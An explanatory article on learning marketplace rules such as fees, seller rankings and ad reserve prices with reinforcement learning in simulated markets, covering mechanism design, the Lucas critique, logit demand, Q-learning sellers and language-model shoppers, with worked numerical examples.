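# Learning platform rules by reinforcement learning in simulated marketplaces, and testing them against strategic agents

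## What a platform mechanism is and why one would learn it

A platform mechanism is the fixed procedure an online marketplace uses to turn what its users do or report into outcomes, such as which seller appears first on a search page, what commission that seller pays, which courier gets an order and what an advertiser owes for a click. Companies have mostly had people write these mechanisms, or rules, using economic theory and trial and error. Since about 2017, researchers have also built simulated marketplaces, filled them with artificial buyers and sellers that adapt to whatever rule they face, and used reinforcement learning to search for rules that do well in the simulation.

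How well a platform's rules work depends on what their designer wants. A company may want fee income this quarter while a regulator wants low prices for buyers, and a rule that serves one can serve the other badly. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (Ma, 2026), a Harvard dissertation on online platforms, weighs a platform's profit against the welfare of the whole market and studies how prices, the matching of buyers with sellers, and product bundling affect both.

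The designer controls only the rule. The participants, who act under it, choose their own prices and bids and decide whether to take part at all. This can go wrong in search ranking, for example. Large shopping sites rank sellers with many past sales higher, on the reasonable idea that such sellers are good at selling, and sellers responded by faking sales. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for Fraudulent Behaviour in E-Commerce* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2018) describes an underground industry that inflates sales records for a fee, which draws buyers' attention to sellers the site didn't mean to promote. Sales records are a good guide to quality only while nobody gains by faking them. Participants are called strategic when they take the rule into account and act for their own gain, and they cause most of the difficulty in designing rules.

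### Honest reports, equilibrium and moving first

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for strategic participants. Its best-known product is the truthful, or incentive-compatible, mechanism, under which nobody can do better than report honestly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the vocabulary of game theory with that of reinforcement learning, checks the standard example case by case. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose you value the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid wins and leaves you 3 better off, as does a bid of 12, but a bid of 5 loses the item. If you value the item at 5 instead, an honest bid loses and costs you nothing, while a bid of 8 wins and leaves you 2 worse off. You can't do better than an honest bid because your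 bid determines only whether you win, and the best rival bid sets the price.

The revelation principle implies that no manipulable rule does better than every truthful one. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives a constructive version of the argument. Any rule can be given a front layer that asks each participant for the truth and then submits whatever lie would have served that participant best. Participants then have no reason to lie to the layer, and the outcomes are the same as before.

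Everyday platforms seldom ask for reports of this kind. For example, a seller on a shopping site posts a price but never states a cost. For such rules, the designer has to work out an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant could gain by changing what it does while the others keep doing the same. The amount a participant could gain from such a change is its deviation gain, which is zero for everyone at an equilibrium.

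A platform also announces its rule before the sellers set their prices. This makes the designer's task a Stackelberg problem, in which a leader commits to a rule, followers see it and respond as best they can, and the leader looks for the rule that gives it the best outcome after they respond. The leader can earn much more by committing first. In a small game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the leader earns 2 if both sides move at once and 3.5 if it can commit in advance to choosing between its two actions with equal probability. The leader loses this advantage if the follower cannot see the commitment.

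### A fee, worked in full

Suppose a platform charges a seller a fee f on each sale. The seller has no other costs, and a share 1 − p of potential buyers will buy at price p. The seller earns (p − f)(1 − p) per potential buyer, which is largest at p = (1 + f)/2. With no fee, the price is 1/2 and half the potential buyers buy. With a fee, the seller raises the price by half the fee, and the share who buy falls to (1 − f)/2. The platform collects f(1 − f)/2 per potential buyer. This peaks at 1/8 when f = 1/2, where the price is 3/4 and a quarter of potential buyers buy.

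Now suppose the designer has only a long record of sales from when the platform charged no fee. It shows a constant price of 1/2, with half the buyers buying. A designer who assumes the price will stay at 1/2 after a fee is introduced predicts fee revenue of f/2. This increases with f, so the designer sets f = 1, the most any buyer would pay for the product, and expects revenue of 0.5. But the seller would now lose money at any price below 1, so it raises the price to 1, nobody buys, and the platform earns nothing.

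| Fee | Revenue the designer predicts | Price the seller sets | Revenue the platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.045 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.094 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The prediction is too high by f²/2. At a fee of 0.1 the error is 0.005, which could be mistaken for noise, so a trial with a small fee would have seemed to confirm the designer's model.

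Raising the fee directly increases revenue, since the platform collects more on each of the 1 − p sales. It also indirectly reduces revenue, because the price rises and the lost sales reduce revenue by f/2 for each unit of extra fee. Garrido-Merchán identifies this indirect effect as what distinguishes a leader in a Stackelberg problem from a player who takes the other side's behaviour as given. The designer in the example left it out. Fresh data alone would not correct this mistake. If the designer raised the fee in small steps, measuring the new price after each one but again treating it as fixed, they would expect a gain from every further step, all the way to f = 1.

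The best fee also depends on whose benefit the designer counts. A fee of f = 1/2 is best for the platform, but it reduces the total benefit to buyers, seller and platform from 3/8 with no fee to 7/32. A designer who wanted to maximize that total and could choose any fee from 0 to 1 would charge nothing.

Platforms plan for such responses. Airbnb (2025) announced that hosts who price through management software would move from a split fee, most of which guests paid on top of the listed price, to a single 15.5% fee taken from the host. Under the split fee, a listing at $100 earned the host $97 and cost the guest about $115. Under the new fee, a host who left the price at $100 would earn $84.50, while one who raised it to $115 would still earn about $97. Airbnb explained this arithmetic to hosts and built a price-adjustment tool into its app for those without such software. A forecast of the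 change's effects based on the old listed prices would have been wrong for every host who followed the advice.

### Behaviour recorded under old rules

The economist Robert Lucas made the general point about governments in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time fitted equations to past data on spending, investment and wages, then used the equations to compare untried policies. Lucas argued that those equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy. People take the policy they face into account when they decide, so a new policy changes the equations. This is the Lucas critique, and it applies even to a model that has forecast very well, because its forecasts were tested while the policy stayed roughly the same.

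Lucas gives the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect had treated every change in the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to disappear will hurry their purchases to catch it. Lucas calculated that a credit which is typically absent for five years and then present for one would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he expected more realistic investment timing to lower the figure somewhat. Similarly, sales data from a week without commission are a poor guide to the effect of ending commission permanently. The same problem arises in a simulation where language models stand in for taxpayers. According to *LLM Economist* (2025), people's responsiveness to tax shifts once the rates change, so the planner has to keep recomputing the best rate.

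Lucas thought prediction was still possible when a rule is fixed and the people under it understand it. An analyst can then work out what they would do by solving their decision problem afresh. The formula (1 + f)/2 comes from this kind of reasoning, which holds the demand curve and the seller's wish for profit fixed and derives the price from them. *ADAGE* (2025), a framework for simulating economies person by person, applies the same idea in software. Lucas's critique applies to simulated people with fixed, hand-written habits as much as to old sales records, so in ADAGE the simulated people relearn their behaviour as an outer program changes the rules. This helps only to the extent that they want what real people want and learn in a similar way.

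### Where theory alone runs out

The fee example is simple enough to solve by hand because it has only one seller, the platform knows that seller's cost, and the seller settles on the best price immediately. None of these conditions holds in a real marketplace.

If the seller pays c to supply each unit, the platform's best fee falls to (1 − c)/2. Suppose half the sellers have no costs and half have costs of 0.4. The platform would like to charge the first group 0.5 and the second 0.3, but it cannot tell them apart. Asking them does not help, because a zero-cost seller who claims to have high costs raises its profit from 0.0625 to 0.1225. The best single fee is 0.4, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Economists have solved some problems of private information completely. For example, a seller auctioning a single item to bidders whose values are spread evenly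 between 0 and 1 earns most by refusing any bid below 1/2, however many bidders there are. But when participants have private information about several things at once, the revenue-maximising rule is mostly unknown.

Sellers' decisions also affect their later sales. Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce*, point out that a seller may accept a low price today to build up a sales record that brings more buyers tomorrow. Sellers usually do not know how the site ranks them, so they experiment, and their experiments change the records on which the ranking depends. A theorist who assumes that everyone has already found the best response may therefore be describing a state the market never reaches. *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration* (Seo, Wang and Parkes, 2026) studies a platform that commits to a policy on when it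 will copy successful products and compete with the sellers who developed them. With one seller, the paper characterises the seller's best strategy and computes the platform's best policy. This characterisation fails when several sellers compete and learn from one another's discoveries, so the paper uses reinforcement learning to find out how they behave.

Some evidence also suggests that sellers still cheat under rules that are truthful in theory. In the study of fake sales, Cai and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of records covering 50,000 sellers to predict how many sales each would fake. They then tested two ranking rules under which a perfectly rational and fully informed seller would have no reason to cheat. The network predicted some cheating anyway, though far less than under a simple greedy ranking, which nonetheless brought in more genuine revenue.

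### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a program's behaviour through trial and reward. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the situation changes. A policy is a function from states to actions, and the program looks for the policy with the largest total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. One run from a starting state to a stopping point is called an episode.

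Cai and colleagues describe the ranking of sellers in these terms. The state consists of each seller's recent share of buyer attention, price, sales and revenue. An action divides the next unit of attention among the sellers, and the reward is the revenue expected from that round. The platform's rule is its policy, which maps the state to a division of attention.

The records don't include the sellers' costs, although prices depend on them. This is called partial observation, and under it a program has to act on its history of observations. The textbook method condenses that history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. One reading of "left" raises the probability that the object is in the left room from 50% to 85%, and a second raises it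 to 97%. A platform can learn something about a seller's cost from a series of prices in the same way, provided it knows how that seller sets prices based on costs.

In the fee example, the program would try a fee, let the seller adjust, record the revenue and move towards fees that brought in more. It would not need a formula for demand or for the seller's price, but it would have to give the seller time to react. If the seller takes a few rounds to react and the program counts only the first round after each change, then when it tries a fee after a period without one, it will measure revenue close to f/2 and repeat the designer's mistake.

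Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares reinforcement learning with dynamic programming, an older, exact method. Dynamic programming requires the probabilities with which each situation leads to the next. Reinforcement learning needs only samples, and a simulator can produce millions of them with little computation. But in Rawat's simulations the exact method generally matched or beat the learned one wherever it was feasible. Learning algorithms can also settle on a poor policy without any visible sign, and their successes depend on accurate simulators. There is therefore no reason to use reinforcement learning on a problem as small as the fee example, only on problems where the exact calculation is impossible.

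### From automated to reinforcement mechanism design

Computers were designing mechanisms before reinforcement learning was used for this. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a program should produce a new mechanism for each setting. The program takes a list of participants, the preferences each might have, the probabilities of those preferences and an objective, and returns the truthful mechanism that best meets the objective. Such a mechanism can work where economists' general-purpose ones do not, for example where participants cannot pay one another. It can also achieve results that impossibility theorems rule out for mechanisms that must handle every conceivable set of preferences, because it only has to handle the listed ones.

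Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mechanism without random choices is computationally hard (NP-complete), even with two participants and total welfare as the aim. If the mechanism may randomise, linear programming can find the best one, which meets the objective at least as well as the best mechanism without random choices and sometimes better. But the mechanism is still a table with an entry for every combination of participants' reports. With ten participants who each have ten possible preferences, the table has ten billion entries for a single round of play. Later researchers replaced the table with trained neural networks, but still did not use reinforcement learning.

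Tang (2017) named the newer approach in *Reinforcement mechanism design*, which starts from practice at the shopping site Taobao and the search engine Baidu. These companies took families of rules from economic theory, and teams of engineers then adjusted the settings by hand. The theory assumed that participants are perfectly rational, play only once, and have private information that is a single number with a known, stable distribution. Tang argued that none of these assumptions held on the platforms and proposed using reinforcement learning to adjust the settings. The state is the history of what participants did and the results, the action is a new group of settings, and the reward is the round's revenue.

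*Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2017) studies the Baidu case, in which the settings are reserve prices, the lowest bids at which the search engine will sell an advertising slot. A neural network forecast each advertiser's bids from that advertiser's past bids and results, and a search program used the forecasts to look ahead when choosing reserve prices. Tang reports that, on eight months of bidding data for 400 keywords, the method earned more than every fixed scheme in the comparison, including the one Baidu was using. A simpler program that always changed whichever reserve price gave the steepest gain in revenue also did very well, so much of the benefit may come simply from adjusting reserve prices over time.

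These early results have a weakness that Tang partly acknowledged. However much data a platform has, nearly all of it comes from the few settings the platform has already used. Using a network trained on that data to predict how advertisers would bid under other settings is the kind of extrapolation Lucas warned about. The study of fake sales is open to the same objection, since its model of the sellers came from records made under the site's existing rankings. Cai and colleagues suggest refitting the model after each rule change, but that requires data from real sellers who have already spent some time under the new rule. The other option is to give simulated sellers their own goals and let them learn how to respond to each rule before it is used on the real platform.

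## How a simulated marketplace and its participants are modelled

A simulated marketplace consists of a market model and a participant model. The market model is a set of formulas that turn prices, fees and rankings into sales. The participant model determines how buyers and sellers behave and how their behaviour changes when the platform changes its rules. The participant model is usually harder to get right because of the Lucas critique.

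### The parts of a simulator

In *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) built a market with ten buyers, ten sellers and one platform, using food delivery as their main example. Each buyer and seller has a place on a square map. One axis stands for the kind of product, such as the cuisine, and the other for its price level. A perfect match is worth 1 to the buyer, and the value falls as the distance between buyer and seller grows.

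The simulation runs for twelve periods of 100 steps each. At the start of each period, the platform sets separate subscription fees for buyers and sellers, and a percentage of each sale to take. Buyers and sellers then decide whether to subscribe. At each step, one buyer looks for something, and if that buyer subscribes, the platform recommends a subscribed seller. The buyer accepts the recommendation, goes directly to a seller they already know, or buys nothing. Going direct takes extra effort, which rises steeply in the middle periods to imitate a lockdown.

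The platform sees who subscribes, what subscribers look for and which recommendations they accept, but not which sellers a buyer already knows or what people buy elsewhere. The program randomly draws the sellers' costs, the sellers each buyer knows, the exact product a buyer wants at each step and the severity of the lockdown. The platform's score is its fee revenue. The program also records total welfare, which is the sum of the buyers' surplus, the sellers' profits and the platform's revenue. A seller who makes no profit for two periods in a row closes permanently, so high fees during a bad spell can drive sellers out for the rest of the simulation.

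*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller market to study which sellers a platform should display. Two sellers repeatedly choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.0 and 2.1. Both have the same unit cost, either 1.0 or 1.5, which they know but the platform does not. They also see each other's past prices. The platform sees the current prices and decides which sellers to show. Its score is consumer surplus, the value consumers expect from the products on offer minus what they pay.

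### Logit demand

Such a market needs a formula for how many people buy at each price, usually the logit model. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) derives it from individual choices. A consumer's value for product i, net of its price, is aᵢ − pᵢ plus a random personal taste, where aᵢ is the product's quality and pᵢ its price. Buying nothing, the outside option, has quality a₀ and its own random taste. The consumer picks the option with the highest net value. The tastes are independent draws from a type I extreme value distribution, a skewed bell curve whose scale μ sets how widely they vary. As μ approaches zero, consumers treat equally good products as perfect substitutes.

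This distribution leads to simple formulas. Let S be exp(a₀/μ) plus the sum of exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) over all displayed sellers. Then, for a displayed seller i with unit cost c:

- Demand, as a share of all consumers: Dᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / S
- Profit per consumer: (pᵢ − c)Dᵢ
- Consumer surplus: U = μ ln S

A hidden seller sells nothing. The surplus formula leaves out a constant that is the same for all prices and displays.

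Gerstgrasser and colleagues set both qualities to 2, the scale to 0.25 and the quality of the outside option to 0. At a price of 1.55, each displayed seller adds exp(0.45/0.25), or about 6.05, to S, and the outside option adds 1. With two such sellers, S is about 13.1, so consumer surplus is 0.25 × ln 13.1 = 0.643. The same calculation gives the other cases.

| Sellers shown | Price | Consumers who buy | Consumer surplus |
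|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.55 | 92% | 0.643 |
| One | 1.55 | 86% | 0.488 |
| One | 1.3143 | 94% | 0.701 |
| Two | 1.3143 | 97% | 0.867 |

When two sellers both charge 1.55, hiding one reduces consumer surplus by 0.155, because some consumers preferred the hidden product. But if competition for the remaining place lowers the price to 1.3143, consumers are better off than with two sellers at 1.55. One seller gives consumers as much surplus as two when its price is lower by μ ln 2, which is 0.173 here, so the price would have to fall below about 1.377 for consumers to gain. With a scale of μ = 0.05, a cut of 0.035 would be enough. Consumers do best under a display rule if the threat of exclusion keeps prices low while both sellers stay on the page.

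The logit model makes the strong assumption that when a seller disappears, its customers divide among the remaining options, including buying nothing, in proportion to those options' shares. If one of two sellers priced at 1.55 disappears, 86% of its customers move to the other seller and the rest buy nothing. The split would be the same if the two products were exact copies, because the model draws a customer's taste for each copy independently. A simulator that uses this model can therefore overstate the value of showing many near-identical listings.

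### Fixed habits and exact calculation

The simplest participant follows a fixed formula. In Wang and colleagues' market, each buyer and seller reconsiders subscribing from time to time. They compare what they would gain on and off the platform, assuming that nobody else changes. They then add a bonus for staying put, which grows slowly with the time since they last switched, and choose at random with logit probabilities that favour the better option. This takes little computation, and a learning program can treat such participants as part of the environment. However, participants can respond only in the ways the formula specifies. Sellers in this market, for example, never change their prices, so they cannot pass a fee on to buyers as the seller in the fee example did. They can only leave the platform or go out of business.

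Exact best response assumes that participants know the market and calculate their most profitable action. In the logit market with both sellers displayed, a seller's profit is highest when its margin p − c equals μ/(1 − D). If both sellers have a cost of 1.0, the equilibrium price is about 1.473 and consumer surplus is 0.715. With the same demand function, sellers maximising their joint profit would charge about 1.925, and surplus would fall to 0.327. A designer who assumes that sellers compete when they actually collude would therefore overestimate consumer surplus by more than a factor of two.

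The calculation is quick for two sellers and one round but becomes very hard as markets grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof that finding the leader's best commitment can be NP-hard with only two followers. There may also be several equilibria, so the designer has to guess which one participants will reach. Assuming exact best responses also leaves out participants' mistakes and the time they take to adjust after a rule changes.

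### Participants who learn

In no-regret learning, participants gradually shift towards actions that do well, and their average payoff approaches that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use a version called multiplicative weights in a market where buyers send a short message before the mechanism makes them offers. Each buyer starts with equal weight on every message. At each update, the weight on message a changes as follows:

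w(a) ← w(a) × (1 + η)^u(a)

Here u(a) is the average payoff of message a given the other buyers' current behaviour, and η, set to 0.1, controls how fast the weights change. The buyer rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities. Suppose one message has an average payoff of 0.16, the other has a payoff of 0, and the other buyers don't change their behaviour. One update raises the probability of the better message from 50% to 50.4%, and 100 updates raise it to 82%.

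If every buyer learns in this way at a suitable speed, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no buyer would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Their latest choices may still keep changing. Because a simulation has to end at some point, Gerstgrasser and colleagues directly compute how much each buyer could gain by deviating, and accept the buyers' behaviour once none could gain more than 0.05 on a normalised payoff scale.

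Each update evaluates every combination of messages. Two buyers with two messages each have only four combinations, but with more buyers and messages the number grows as fast as the table in Conitzer and Sandholm's method. The updates also give participants information that real ones lack, since a real seller learns what its own price earned but not what every other price would have earned. Because the updates evaluate each action against the other participants' current behaviour, they leave out the fear of retaliation, which can stop a real seller from undercutting a rival.

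Q-learning requires less information. Each seller keeps a table of estimates of what every price is worth in the long run in every situation. In the display market, a situation s is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 225 situations, 15 prices and 3,375 entries. After charging p, earning profit π and arriving in the new situation s′, the seller updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − η)Q(s, p) + η[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

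The maximum runs over all prices p′. The learning rate η is 0.15, and the discount factor δ, which weighs the future against the present, is 0.95. Suppose the entry is 3.0, the profit is 0.254 (what each seller earns at a price of 1.55 and a cost of 1.0) and the best entry in the new situation is 3.2. The new entry is then 0.85 × 3.0 + 0.15 × (0.254 + 0.95 × 3.2), or about 3.044.

The seller normally charges the price with the highest entry, but in round t it picks a price at random with probability exp(−0.000004t). This probability takes about 1.15 million rounds to fall to 1%, which would be more than two years if the seller changed its price every minute. The simulation ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds. The result is stable but may not be an equilibrium. Training the platform once requires 20,000 of these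 simulations.

Brero and colleagues use Q-learning to describe how sellers with pricing software behave, whether or not they reach equilibrium. Such sellers can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, which a one-round equilibrium calculation rules out. But the Q-learning table treats each price separately, so a seller that learns 1.55 sells well learns nothing about 1.47. Each simulation also starts with fresh tables, whereas real sellers bring habits from the old rule to a new one. The simulated sellers also cannot read an announcement and change their prices the same day, as Airbnb's hosts could.

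Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned to similar situations and handle far richer information. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried it on a market in which two players of the video game Space Invaders trade ammunition and each sees only their own screen. Retraining the responding player for every candidate rule would have taken too much computation, so they trained one network against many possible rules. Its input included the other side's terms for five trades, which let it respond to a new rule without further training. Each stage of training took about two million steps of play.

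This shortcut works only if new rules resemble those used in training, and so far it covers only a single responding participant. In early runs, the network playing the seller set prices that did not vary reliably with the buyer's terms, and the team had to redesign part of the network. A designer could easily miss this kind of failure and optimise a rule against a participant that barely responds to it.

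### Participants copied from records

The participants described so far pursue goals that a designer has given them. A platform with enough records can copy observed behaviour instead. Cai and colleagues did this for sellers who fake sales, using records of each seller's daily page views, sales and revenue, along with measures such as refund rates and service scores. They counted a sale as fake if it came from a buyer whom the platform's detection team always penalised. The labels therefore miss any fraud that the team did not catch. The researchers also removed products that never sold, which made up nearly a third of the data, and products under 3 yuan, on which detection worked badly.

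The network took 64 days of a seller's history as input and predicted the seller's fake sales over the following four days. It was right 82% of the time about whether a seller would fake any sales. The test set was half cheats and half honest sellers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. If only one seller in twenty cheated, and the network misclassified cheats and honest sellers at the same rate, about four in five of the sellers it flagged would be honest. Accuracy fell only to 80% when the researchers withheld the history of fake sales, which they take as a sign that fraudulent sellers have recognisable patterns. It may also mean that the network mostly recognises a type of seller, which is different from predicting how a seller would react to a new ranking.

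To simulate a day, the program predicts each seller's fake sales, draws a price from a bell curve fitted to that seller's past prices, runs the ranking rule and samples the real sales. The simulated sellers therefore never adjust their prices to the ranking. Running the fitted network takes little computation, so the researchers could train a ranking policy on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 days each. But the three months of records contain no evidence of how sellers behave after two years under an unfamiliar rule.

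*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models the customers of the shopping site Taobao. The researchers began with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates artificial customers and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator kept producing the most common types of customer, so they added terms to its objective that rewarded variety and a realistic mix of types. They trained a second model to choose whether a customer buys, turns the page or leaves after seeing a page of results. They rewarded this model when a classifier could not tell its behaviour from real records. During training they also imitated the search engine's behaviour, to help the customer model cope with different ranking policies.

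The roughly 400 million records came from a live test in which Taobao ranked products at random for some customers. This partly answers the objection that platforms have data only from the few settings they have used, but it meant showing those customers poor results. The model has no sellers, and it does not predict prices or the number of visitors. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the simulator is also limited because it represents products only as lists of 27 numbers and because what the platform shows does not affect what the user does in the next round.

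### Language models as shoppers and sellers

A language model can play a shopper or seller from a written description, without a formula for its behaviour or records from the platform. In the simulator from *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025), buyers and sellers of datasets have explicit goals and plan their searches, purchases and prices in ordinary language. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) has five language models play both sides of a retail sale, in every pairing, for 120 products, which makes 3,000 runs. The models have no assigned personalities, and the differences between them stand in for the variety of human customers. Five models are a poor substitute for the range of tastes that even the logit model includes.

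Prompted models can also produce simulated shoppers who buy more often than real people do. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, compared several simulators with recorded sessions from a large East Asian marketplace. Real shoppers had a conversion rate of about 14%, compared with 64% for RecAgent, which relies on prompting alone, and 31% for Agent4Rec, another prompted simulator. A designer who tested prices on these simulated shoppers would overestimate sales.

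The researchers then trained their own simulator, RecVerse, on real sessions. It takes screenshots as input, keeps notes on what the shopper seems to want, and is rewarded for how closely its whole session resembles a real one. Training brought most measures of its behaviour close to those of real shoppers, but its conversion rate fell to 5%, well below theirs. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges still found the real sessions more realistic 74% of the time.

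Running such shoppers takes a lot of computation because the model has to read a page and write out its reasoning at every step. If a market took a million rounds to settle, as with Q-learning, each participant would have to make a million decisions. In practice, runs with language-model participants are therefore short, and the participants adapt through what they can read and remember during the run rather than through slow trial and error.

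### What calibration can check

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its output matches records of the real market. Wang and colleagues loosely checked their simulator against such records. Purchases on their platform rose by about half during the simulated lockdown, much like the surge in food delivery in Atlanta in spring 2020. The match supports their account of how a lockdown affects demand, but it is weak evidence about how sellers respond to fees, because many other models of sellers would produce the same surge.

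Economists call this the identification problem. Rawat describes it as the question of whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. He says this is the central difficulty for econometricians, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers own their simulators and can generate as much data as they like. More simulated data does not help, however, if the simulator models the market incorrectly.

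The gap can be large in the logit market. Suppose a platform has always displayed one seller at a price of 1.55, and 86% of consumers bought. A quality of 2 with a scale of 0.25 fits this record exactly, and so does a quality of 2.45 with a scale of 0.5. If the price rose to 2, the first pair of settings predicts that 50% would buy and the second predicts 71%. Consumer surplus at the current price also differs, at 0.488 with the first pair and 0.976 with the second. Sales data at another price would identify the right settings, provided that demand really is logit.

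Even a platform that knew demand perfectly might not know how sellers set their prices. Two sellers who both charge 1.925 could be colluding with a cost of 1.0 or competing with a cost of about 1.53, and their sales would be the same in both cases. If the platform refused to display anyone charging more than 1.55, the colluding sellers could still make 0.55 per sale, while the competing sellers would make about 0.02 and might leave. To tell these cases apart, the platform would need to know the sellers' costs or have a record of how they reacted to some earlier change.

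A simulator can also match aggregate figures while predicting individual shoppers poorly. Tang and colleagues varied how much RecVerse's reward depended on choosing the kinds of products the real shopper chose. With a low weight on this match, the average session length was within 0.3 steps of the real figure, but the hit rate on the exact products was 5%. With a weight a thousand times higher, the hit rate rose to 10% and the error in session length grew to 2.8 steps. Comparing each simulated shopper with the person it copies is a stricter test, and *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) does this for shopping decisions, feedback, browsing and survey answers.

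Shi and colleagues found that Virtual Taobao resembled the real platform in its mix of customer types, their purchase rates, and how purchase rates changed over a day. They also tested how well a ranking policy trained on one day's data would last by running it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. A policy trained using a simpler method of copying customers did worse than random ranking after a month. The simulator was also less accurate for rankings unlike those in the data, so the researchers penalised the policy for straying too far from them.

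Finally, they ran the trained policy on the real site. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages it produced, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies learned directly from the records. This is much better evidence than a match with old data, because the ranking was new. But it is evidence only about customers, and sellers who noticed the new ranking could still change their prices or fake sales to suit it.

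## How the platform is trained while the participants adapt

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns in an environment that stays the same, but a platform's environment changes when its participants are also learning. When the platform changes a fee, the sellers' most profitable prices change, and when sellers change their prices, the platform's past revenue becomes a poor guide to what the fee earns now. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) explain in *The AI Economist* that the participants' reward function keeps changing, so behaviour that used to be best may no longer be. Both sides also experiment, and each can mistake the other's experiments for random variation.

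Participants may also need many episodes to learn how a new rule affects them, while the platform collects its reward immediately. The designer in the fee example could therefore raise the fee step by step to 1 and expect a gain each time. Training methods differ mainly in how much of the participants' adjustment they take into account before each rule change.

### Training both sides at once

The most direct method trains the platform and the participants at the same time. In the AI Economist, simulated workers gather wood and stone on a map, trade them and build houses for money. A program called the planner plays the platform's role, setting tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The simulation divides the proceeds equally among the workers. The planner receives data on prices, trades and possessions but not on the workers' skills. Each worker's reward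 rises with money and falls with effort, while the planner's reward rises with social welfare, measured for example as total income multiplied by an index of equality.

A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) gives the full procedure. Each round of training runs 30 copies of the economy for 200 steps. The program uses this experience to update the workers' shared neural network 40 times and the planner's network four times. The planner's learning rate is a third of the workers', so the workers can adapt faster than the taxes change.

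That is not enough to make training work. Most actions cost effort and few bring in money, so workers who have not yet learned to build houses lose by working. Taxes on what little they earn make this worse. The workers may then learn to do nothing, and a planner whose workers do nothing learns nothing useful about taxes. Zheng and colleagues introduce the difficulties gradually, which is known as curriculum learning:

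1. The workers first train without taxes while the cost of effort gradually rises. The 2021 version gives the length of this stage as 50 million steps in its text and 25 million in its table of settings.
2. Taxes arrive with a cap of 10% on every rate, and the cap rises over the next 27 million steps.
3. The planner at first sets rates almost at random. The pressure to do so fades over the first 50 million steps with taxes.
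4. Both sides continue learning until they have trained with taxes for a billion steps.

The pressure comes from a bonus in the planner's objective for entropy, a measure of randomness. Entropy is the sum of −π ln π over the options, where π is the probability of each. The planner has 22 options for each bracket, so the entropy for a bracket ranges from 0, if the planner always picks the same option, to ln 22 (about 3.1), if all options are equally likely.

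Random taxes help because the workers can see the current rates and learn to respond to every kind of schedule. A network trained only on low taxes will react arbitrarily to high ones. After training on random taxes, the workers can adjust as soon as the rates change, so the planner sees their reaction within the same episode. In the fee example, a seller trained on random fees would charge (1 + f)/2 as soon as it saw the fee, and the platform's revenue in every trial would equal its long-run revenue of f(1 − f)/2.

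The training record supports this explanation. The published version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports that social welfare fell while random taxes were being phased in and began to rise at about 30 million steps, when the planner could start optimising. When the randomness faded too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Welfare still swung widely early in training, but it ended higher than under the standard tax schedules used for comparison. Separate runs in the same setting also produced similar tax schedules. The median distance between them, on a standard measure, was 0.15, compared with 0.57 between runs in different settings.

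There is no general proof that training both sides together will find a good rule. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite guarantees by Frankel and colleagues (2025) for a leader that keeps adjusting while its followers learn, but these hold only under strong conditions on the followers' game, which, among other things, ensure that it has a single equilibrium.

### Looking ahead through a learning step

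A platform can also calculate how its rule will change what participants learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a designer who pays or taxes participants. Each round has four steps:

1. Participants act under the current rule.
2. Each participant takes a learning step based on the results, and the program records how that step depended on the rule.
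3. The updated participants act again, and the designer measures its objective on this second batch of experience.
4. The designer adjusts the rule in the direction that would have increased the objective. The second batch then serves as the first batch of the next round.

The adjustment in step 4 uses the chain rule from calculus. For each participant, the program multiplies the rule's effect on the participant's learned behaviour by that behaviour's effect on the designer's objective. It then adds up these products and subtracts the rule's direct effect on the cost of the incentives. The result is called a meta-gradient because it is a gradient taken through another learner's gradient step.

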